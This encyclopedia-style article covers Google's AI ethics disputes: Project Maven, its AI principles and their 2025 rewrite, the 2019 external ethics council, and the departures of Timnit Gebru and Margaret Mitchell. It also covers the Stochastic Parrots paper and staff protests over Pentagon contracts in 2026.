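# Tom Simonite's Wired reporting on Google's AI ethics turmoil, 2018 to 2021

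## Simonite's beat and Google's 2018 AI principles

From 2018 to 2021, Google was in a dispute with its staff and outside researchers over the ethics of its work on artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute began over a military contract, and protests against the contract led Google to publish AI principles in June 2018. In the spring of 2019, the company announced an outside ethics council and soon dissolved it. Over the winter of 2020 to 2021, Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI research team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and some academics then refused its money. Tom Simonite covered AI for the American technology magazine Wired throughout this period.

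Simonite came to Wired in June 2017 from MIT Technology Review, where he had been San Francisco bureau chief. He was a senior writer on AI until July 2022, when he moved to editing business stories, according to Roush (2022), in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*. He joined The Washington Post in 2024. The hiring notice, which Talking Biz News carried, lists his inside story of Gebru's removal from Google among his more important pieces. This account relies on other sources' descriptions of the Wired stories. There is little independent record of his coverage of the military contract. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Simonite's *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (2018) under the date 29 May, three days before Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse. The headline covers the Pentagon's plans for the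 programme as well as the dispute inside Google.

### The drone contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to video from military drones. Google signed on that September. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, described the work as "low-res object identification" in drone footage and said the overall intent was to save lives. The software found and labelled objects of interest, which a human analyst then reviewed. Google contributed engineering help and its freely available machine-learning tools.

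The public learned of Google's part in March 2018. In April, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, puts the figure at about 4,000, so employees were probably still signing it. The letter's best-known line was "Google should not be in the business of war." A dozen employees then resigned according to Castelino, or "dozens" according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

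More than 1,000 academics backed the employees with a letter of their own, which one of the first signatories published as *Open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018). The signatories made two arguments, the second more speculative than the first. First, the United States was already carrying out "signature strikes", which target people for patterns of behaviour seen from the air rather than for anything they are known to have done. The signatories argued that Google would become implicated in these strikes, and that more accurate image analysis would not fix what was wrong with them. Second, they predicted that as commanders came to trust the image labels, they would be tempted to reduce human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board the drones, and the signatories thought it was a short step from there to drones that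 kill without supervision.

They asked Google to end the contract, to commit not to develop military technology or let the military use the personal data it holds, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Google agreed to much less. An executive reportedly told staff on 1 June that Google would not extend its work on Maven. On 7 June Greene confirmed that Google would not take follow-on contracts, but said that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would finish the existing one, which ran into 2019. Maven continued with other contractors.

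### What Google promised

Google published the principles on the same day as Greene's post. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, presented them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google's seven aims were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six.

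The last of these gives Google most of its discretion. To judge a likely use, Google said it would weigh how close the technology is to a harmful application, whether it is unique or widely available, how large its effects would be, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. The final consideration seemed minor in 2018 but became important once the product was a general-purpose language model.

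Google also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there is a material risk of harm Google may go ahead if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to hurt people or to "directly facilitate" injury;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
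- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The principles still allowed military work. Google said it would continue working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would look for more such work because it helps keep service members and civilians safe.

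The company's case for this arrangement was reasonable on its face. AI has large benefits, many of its uses are impossible to foresee, and a firm that sells general tools needs some way to decide which customers to serve. Greene said Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract, and conceded it "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge.

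### Testing the wording

Each of the four exclusions contains a qualifier, and critics objected to three of these qualifiers. Peter Asaro of The New School, who had organised a letter from academics against Maven, criticised the one on surveillance. In a comment that appears in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he pointed out that states still dispute the norms on espionage, cyberoperations, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. A promise not to violate a norm excludes very little if the norm isn't settled. Asaro expected Google's conduct to matter more than its statement. Kelleher likewise found it unclear which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covers.

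In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, Abdul Rahim, Amnesty International's researcher on arms and AI, argued that either Maven breaks the principles and Google has no excuse for working on it until 2019, or Maven complies with them and the principles have fundamental loopholes. Abdul Rahim also asked who decides what counts as "widely accepted" in the clause on human rights.

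Greene had already implied that the principles allowed Maven when she said that Google would complete the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles". That is defensible on a literal reading, because software that labels objects in a video does not obviously have injury as its principal purpose. One could argue that it "directly facilitates" injury when a strike follows, but a company lawyer could argue the opposite, and the surveillance clause is no clearer. So the principles probably did not rule out the contract that had prompted them. Google had made a separate business decision to end its part in Maven, under pressure from staff, six days before it published the principles.

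Leggett's *Google sets limits on its use of AI* summarises Wired's report on the principles without naming the reporter. A Google employee told the magazine that such rules would be hard to trust if only Google interpreted and enforced them, and that outside oversight would reduce the risk of business interests skewing decisions. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a later critique of AI ethics at work, makes a more general objection. It treats voluntary guidelines as a conflict of interest, because companies use them to fend off regulation, and takes Google as its example of how ethics rules fail when a company writes them alone. Google briefly tried an outside council in 2019.

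### Back to the Pentagon

For a few months the principles, or at least the protest, seemed to constrain Google. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. But its executives disliked the resulting reputation for opposing national security work. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, called this perception "frustrating" at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and said the company was "eager to do more". In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded a $9 billion cloud contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites this award in its discussion of the period after Maven. Google could do this work without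 changing the 2018 principles, which had always allowed cloud services for the military.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list of excluded applications. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had meanwhile published frameworks a company could draw on. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, arguing that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security.

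Google's *Our AI Principles*, which replaced the 2018 version in 2025, keeps some of the old language. Google still commits to proceeding where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and to using human oversight to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new text drops the references to weapons and surveillance, and replaces the 2018 list of things Google would not do with considerations it will weigh.

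Tiku and De Vynck reported divided opinion in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, thought it made sense for the policy to "reflect the new reality". The pledge had by then set Google apart from OpenAI, which had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic, which was selling to defence agencies through Palantir. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee at the University of California, San Diego, saw nothing new in the talk of competition. She said the American state had routinely broken the legal limits to which Google appealed, which showed "the emptiness of Google's promises". The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the company had replaced commitments with vague language when more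 safeguards were needed. The change was also awkward for Hassabis, who had said in a 2015 interview that the terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind barred any military or surveillance use of its technology.

### The classified agreement and the protests of 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". On 1 May the government announced such agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists faster synthesis of data and support for "warfighter decision-making" among the aims. Anthropic had refused the "any lawful" wording, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

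*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of Google's terms. The contract lists two uses that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise. Lawyers whom Nolan consulted or cites see no enforceable duty in those phrases. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google has to remove any safety filter that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found more of a guarantee in the small part of its own contract that OpenAI had published. These comparisons all rest on partial texts. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had released no meaningful detail about any of the eight contracts, and asked for the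 full wording (Warren, 2026).

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Publicly, it described itself as one of a broad consortium of suppliers and said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. In February, it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. The official reason was a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. So some internal check remained after the 2018 list was gone. It is doubtful that the list would have blocked the April deal anyway, since causing injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model.

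More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to reject the deal, and about a thousand eventually signed, a fraction of the 2018 figure. This time Google did not give way. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from the company over Maven, blamed layoffs, which weaken employees' bargaining position. She also said Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so "it is harder to organize internally now." A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the contract.

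Resignations followed through the year. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had spent months pressing for stricter terms, had quit by mid-July. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted after the deal that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with Google's rewrite of the principles in February 2025, unless Hassabis meant the rewritten version.

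Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC spoke to several more DeepMind workers around the same time, some of whom had recently resigned, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

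Those who stayed turned to labour law. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes between unions and employers, to trigger a ballot at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays Wired's coverage, reports that roughly 1,000 staff were eligible and quotes the company as saying it had "acted in good faith from the outset". By 1 December organisers were preparing for a vote among some 1,200 London employees. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), they want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

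## The outside ethics council of 2019

In 2018 a Google employee told Wired that outside oversight would make the AI principles easier to trust. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a modest version of this, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), with eight members from outside the company. Google dissolved the council nine days later, before its members had met.

### Eight members and four meetings

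Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that the council would complement Google's internal process for applying the principles and consider hard cases such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, listed further subjects for the council: how AI can help authoritarian states, how algorithms produce unequal outcomes, and whether to work on military applications.

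The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Members spoke for themselves, not their institutions, and Google encouraged them to share general lessons in their other work. The announcement did not oblige Google to follow the council's advice, consult it before launching a product, or explain itself when it disagreed.

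Five of the eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University studied the economics of privacy, Luciano Floridi of Oxford was a philosopher of information, and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996. Bubacarr Bah was a mathematician in South Africa, and De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation, taught in Hong Kong. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who later ran the CIA; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's (2019) longer biography of James describes a career in government and public policy but no work on technology.

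*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives the most detailed account of what the council would have done. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the members to spend a full day "stress testing" it at their first meeting, which was at least a quarter of the time it expected from them all year. Bryson had planned to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet. She objects to the common label "ethics board". In her account, Google wanted advice from people it would never have in house, and never intended to give them executive control. Bryson was a disappointed member relying partly on what Google staff told her, but the detail about the policy suggests that Google had some real work in mind for the council.

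### From announcement to dissolution

The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) describes the immediate criticism on social media. Critics objected to James because of her comments about transgender people and immigration and the Heritage Foundation's record on climate change, and to Gibbens because her company worked in defence and Google had only recently promised to leave Project Maven. Others asked why the remaining members had agreed to take part. Bryson replied that her knowledge would be more useful to the council than her reputation would be to Google, though she doubted that she could "secure anything against a $1T company".

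Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he didn't believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, and gave no further reason.

On 1 April a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal. By 5:30 p.m. New York time, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Vox's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, quoted by Currier, says that Gibbens was also the subject of a petition and that she and James were two of the council's three women. When someone asked Bryson, the third, whether she was comfortable serving with James, she answered, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people."

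Floridi said that Google had not told him in advance who the other members would be, and he supported the campaign to remove James. But he kept his seat, arguing that he should try to make a difference before resigning, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019).

On 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council. "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted," the company said in a statement. It said it would start again and look for another way to hear from outsiders. By then nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders had signed the letter, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes it to 2,476 "Googlers".

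Vox broke the news that Google had dissolved the council, and The Verge had earlier reported on staff's internal messages. No independent account of a Simonite story on the council has surfaced, so this episode cannot count towards his contribution.

Google removed every member of the council, though the signatories had asked it to remove only one. The campaigners celebrated anyway. Bryson was scornful. She had expected the company either to defend a difficult choice or to correct it, and had not believed the people who told her that Google "would actually just bail".

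### The argument over James

The signatories objected to James's public positions, including her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination by sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, quotes their accusation that Google cared more about "proximity to power" than about the welfare of immigrants and of transgender and other LGBTQ people. They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about AI. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed, said staff had been asking the company to include marginalised people in these discussions, but it had done the opposite.

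Another argument against James's appointment was specific to AI. Researchers had shown that some AI systems misidentify transgender people. One of the employees who drafted the letter told MIT Technology Review that when AI fails, it fails for the same groups that the Heritage Foundation's policies already aim to harm. If that is right, James's views bore directly on the council's work, since fairness in machine learning was one of its two announced topics. This argument is better than the general complaint that she was a reactionary, which would apply to a seat on any Google panel.

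Google never publicly explained why it had chosen James. The explanations are second-hand but mostly agree. Bryson wrote on the day of the announcement that she had challenged Google before about some of its associations, and that the company said it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP" (the Republican Party). According to a passage of the open letter quoted by Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for the appointment defended it inside Google as "diversity of thought". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have meant to appease its critics on the right, and noted that Sundar Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement. The timing alone is weak evidence, but Bryson's remark supports the same explanation.

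Bryson later gave a fuller list of what Google told her it had looked for. It wanted people who knew things the company did not, differed widely from one another, spoke bluntly, and could listen and change their minds. Bryson thought Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted by those criteria. She called herself a liberal and said she would have tried to persuade James of her views had they met.

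James replied in The Washington Post with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), which the Heritage Foundation republished. She wrote that she had accepted the invitation to offer a conservative perspective and test her thinking against people who might disagree. The invitation had reassured her, because her foundation depended on Google's products and worried about reports that the company suppressed conservative voices. She found it odd to be called a bigot as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation". At 12 she had been one of two dozen black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. The staff campaign reminded her of that hostility, and she accused Google of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob".

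James wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her about a seeming contradiction between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance" of every human being. She did not discuss the Equality Act or defend the positions that the signatories had cited. She also asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". Conservative support of this kind fits Bryson's account of what the company wanted, and it is a reason for Google to want James on the council that has little to do with the quality of advice on face recognition.

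Much of the disagreement was about what a seat on the council meant. Bryson treated it as a source of information, because a panel of people who agree with each other will miss things, and an adviser with objectionable views can be outargued. The signatories treated it as an endorsement, writing that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views". Both descriptions are partly right, but if Google chose members partly to convince Republicans, it was itself using the seats as a public signal and could hardly complain when employees read them that way. The council's lack of power made this worse, because the membership of a panel that can decide little matters more as a statement about whom the company respects.

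### Advice without power

Even if Google had replaced James and Gibbens with people nobody objected to, the council would still have met four times a year to comment on policies that Google had written and did not have to change.

Several critics thought this was the more serious problem. O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, quote Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who saw the council as part of a trend he calls "ethics-washing", in which companies make a show of ethics to avoid regulation. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Maven, said a company that sets up oversight with no authority to restrain it seems to be "doing it for the press of it all". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought such efforts were a positive step overall, but pointed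 out that the chief executive still decides which suggestions to adopt.

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* gathered proposals for what the company should do next, many of which concerned power. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with clear authority to reject projects, guided by international human rights law. He added that this framework should exclude anyone with a record of discrimination, which would have settled the argument over membership in advance. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, asked for real oversight authority, public accountability, and published criteria for choosing members. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, traced the problem to AI principles flexible enough that Google would not have to sacrifice long-term growth. He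 thought a board with robust powers would help if it also had to be transparent.

Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that the council's four meetings a year could change the course of research or products when Google develops software in short, continuous cycles. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job", and would rather give power to a company's antagonists than to friendly partners. Patrick Lin of Cal Poly complained that the panel had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, thought Google should change who puts such groups together, and said it was a huge mistake not to tell members whom they would be working with.

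A veto would fix the weakness O'Sullivan describes, but it would also make the fight over membership fiercer, because members could block products. Google would have more reason to pick people it expected to agree with it. The proposals also don't explain why a company would voluntarily give up that power. Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, could not imagine any panel's recommendation preventing a company from doing what the market demands. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google and instead told readers to press their representatives for regulation. O'Sullivan also thought government regulation would be necessary, whatever boards companies set up.

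An advisory council can be useful because its members can object in public or resign, which could hurt a company that recruited them for their credibility. Floridi kept resignation in reserve for this reason. The council might have improved the face recognition policy, and Bryson believed that everyone would be less safe because it never met. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what was in the policy or how Google would have responded.

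Google could end ATEAC whenever it liked. The council had no more protection than the independent review panel at DeepMind Health. When ATEAC began, The Register noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had recently disbanded that panel, shortly after the panel urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google.

### Meredith Whittaker leaves Google

Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, was among the employees who opposed James's appointment. She had also helped organise a walkout in November 2018 by some 20,000 staff protesting against Google's handling of sexual harassment. When the council ended, she said she was honoured to have worked with people demanding an ethics of technology centred on justice, "not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

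On 22 April, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, accused the company of retaliation in an internal letter. Whittaker wrote that just after Google announced the end of the council, she learned that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and her position at AI Now. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that Google denied this. A spokesperson said that the company regularly gives employees new assignments as its needs change and that "there has been no retaliation here".

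The timing supports Whittaker's suspicion but does not prove it, because she had by then led or joined several protests and any reassignment would have followed one of them. Google's statement did not address her claim about AI Now. Business Insider reported that Stapleton left in June, and SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019) reported that Whittaker had left by mid-July.

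## How Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google

Google still had its own ethics researchers after it dissolved the outside council and Whittaker left. Mitchell had started the Ethical AI team in 2017, a year after joining the company from Microsoft, when two colleagues asked her to be their manager. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* traces the team's history using accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees and academics. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous".

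Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. A study she had co-written that year found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. By December 2020 the team had about 12 members, who did their own research and advised other parts of Google.

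### Model cards

One of the team's ideas spread well beyond Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu, Gebru and six colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every machine-learning model they release. On the card, developers describe the model, its intended uses, the uses they advise against, how they tested it and on what data, and any ethical concerns.

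The main requirement is that developers break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. A model can have a good average score but fail often for darker-skinned women, and separate scores for women and for darker-skinned people can partly hide the problem too. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed discrimination suit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

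The paper includes two finished model cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. The authors don't require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accept that a full description of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". OpenAI later published a card for its language model GPT-3. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on a model's downloads.

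### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and three Google colleagues worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major on a question less convenient for companies than filling in model cards: whether they should keep building larger language models at all. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed existing research and reported no new experiments. Language models had grown from 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in Google's BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in Google's Switch-C in 2021.

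Bender and colleagues start with energy and money. An earlier study had estimated that training one model with neural architecture search, an automated way to find the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That figure is a poor guide to an ordinary training run, since the same study estimated about 0.65 tonnes for BERT, although developers usually train a model many times. The argument about fairness is stronger. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. High costs also shut poorer researchers out of the field.

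The longest argument concerns training data. Developers collect vast amounts of text from the web, but that text does not represent all people equally. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make this worse. The makers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which excluded text from LGBTQ communities as well as pornography.

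Models learn the biases in this text. BERT, for example, associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Testing can't find every problem, because auditors have to know in advance which groups to check, and the automated tools that score text for toxicity are also biased. Bender and colleagues therefore want developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly. This is much stricter than requiring a model card, and would probably have ruled out the largest models of the time.

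The title refers to their claim that a language model stitches together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, so fluent errors can mislead them. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The authors recommend that researchers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, consult the people a system may harm, and hold "pre-mortems", where a team imagines its project has failed and works out why. They also want more research that does not depend on ever larger models. They do not call for a ban, and they discuss how to keep benefits such as better captions for deaf people.

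### Did Gebru resign?

Gebru submitted the paper for internal research review on 7 October 2020 and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. On the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told her in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the five Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, later confirmed that he and Kacholia had made the decision, and both sides agree on these events.

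This account comes mainly from Gebru, and Dean's statement does not contradict it. She had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. She asked what was wrong with the paper and learned that her manager could read her a confidential document of criticisms, but she could not know who had written it. She told MIT Technology Review that she spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, which she sent hoping for "further conversation rather than just further orders". The following Monday, Kacholia asked her only to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

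Gebru then sent an email setting out conditions, and the main dispute is over what it meant. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces two other emails from that week but not this one. Dean said Gebru demanded the name of everyone consulted about the paper and their exact feedback, and wrote that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date". According to Vice, Gebru said she offered to take her name off the paper in return for openness about the review, and that if Google refused, they would negotiate a date for her to leave.

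Gebru also emailed an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, describing the order to withdraw the paper and telling colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". Platformer published the email in full. She argued that more documents on diversity would achieve nothing because Google's leaders faced no consequences for failing to hire or keep women and minorities. She suggested seeking outside pressure instead, for example from the Congressional Black Caucus.

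On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. The message also described her email to the list as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She had first heard the news from a member of her team. Gebru says she never resigned but was "resignated".

Even by Dean's account, Gebru had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google instead chose the date, cut off her email and cited her conduct, which looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation. According to Vice, California law treats workers as fired if they give a future leaving date and their employer then ends the job immediately.

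Staff protested immediately with an open letter asking Google to explain to the team and the public how it had rejected the paper, and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them Google employees. By 15 December the signatories included over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others. On 9 December Sundar Pichai promised an inquiry, but Google did not reinstate Gebru.

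### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean gave his reasons in an email to staff the morning after Gebru's removal. One was that the authors shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, when Google requires two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for reviewers. Nobody disputes the one-day gap, but someone at Google had approved the paper, and the company then took about six weeks to object. Gebru's team replied with figures from Google's review records, reported by Vice, showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Since many of their colleagues broke the same rule, it was a weak reason to make the authors withdraw the paper.

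On substance, Dean complained that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He gave as examples later work showing that large models could be much more efficient and recent work on reducing bias. The authors revised the paper after the dispute, so the published version is an imperfect test of his complaint. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) is more useful because it describes the draft, which had 128 references and mentioned efforts to shrink language models, cut their computing costs and measure their bias. The authors argued that this work had not gone far enough.

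Dean was wrong if he meant that the paper had ignored efficiency. The published version cites several methods for making models smaller, and notes that some of the smaller models match or beat the original BERT. He had a better case on bias. Even the published version has much more about finding bias than about techniques for removing it from a trained model, and its preferred remedy is to choose better data. A reviewer could fairly have asked for another paragraph or two on those techniques.

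That would normally lead to a revision. Gebru said she had repeatedly asked Google whether it wanted anything added or removed, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions for further references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference, FAccT, had its own peer review and published the paper in March 2021.

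Some outsiders had scholarly objections. Goldberg (2021) published one that January in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, and predicted that the controversy would lead to *Stochastic Parrots* being very widely read.

### The paper, the email and the diversity complaints

One explanation for Gebru's removal is commercial. Kahn (2020) points out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that BERT helped power Google's search results and ran best on chips that only Google's cloud customers could rent. Dean's wording gives this explanation some support. In the version of his email that The Jakarta Post (2020) quotes, gaps in the paper "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it". Google had been willing to let the paper appear without its employees' names, which would have protected the company's reputation without fixing a bad literature review.

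Dave and Dastin of Reuters found that Google had added an extra review in 2020 for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers whose draft mentioned YouTube had to report that they had "updated to remove all references to Google products". Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters that Google was beginning to interfere with studies of harm from technology.

However, most of the paper's criticisms were already public. Kahn notes that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 discussed bias and environmental impact and won a major award, even though GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product. Google had much less to fear from such criticism than OpenAI did. Kahn suggests that a large company might still dislike paying its staff to publish it.

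Another explanation is Gebru's email to the mailing list, which Google itself cited. Dean told staff that Gebru had urged hundreds of people to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This paraphrase is uncharitable, because Gebru wanted colleagues to pursue the same goal with different tactics. But many employers would react badly to a manager who told staff, as Gebru did, that the company's diversity work was pointless and that outside pressure might work better.

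Gebru wrote the email after Google acted against the paper, so it can't have prompted that decision. It may be why Google didn't wait for her to return from holiday and negotiate a leaving date.

Gebru had also been in conflict with her superiors for two years. In late 2018 she and a colleague reported that a researcher in Dean's division faced accusations of sexual harassment at another institution. About a month later Dean put the researcher in charge of a significant new project, according to Bloomberg. Google dismissed him in July 2019. The company told Bloomberg that it investigates all allegations and that many of these accounts are inaccurate. In 2020 Gebru's team spent months answering questions from Waymo, Google's sister company, before the team could study whether self-driving cars detect pedestrians of every skin colour equally well.

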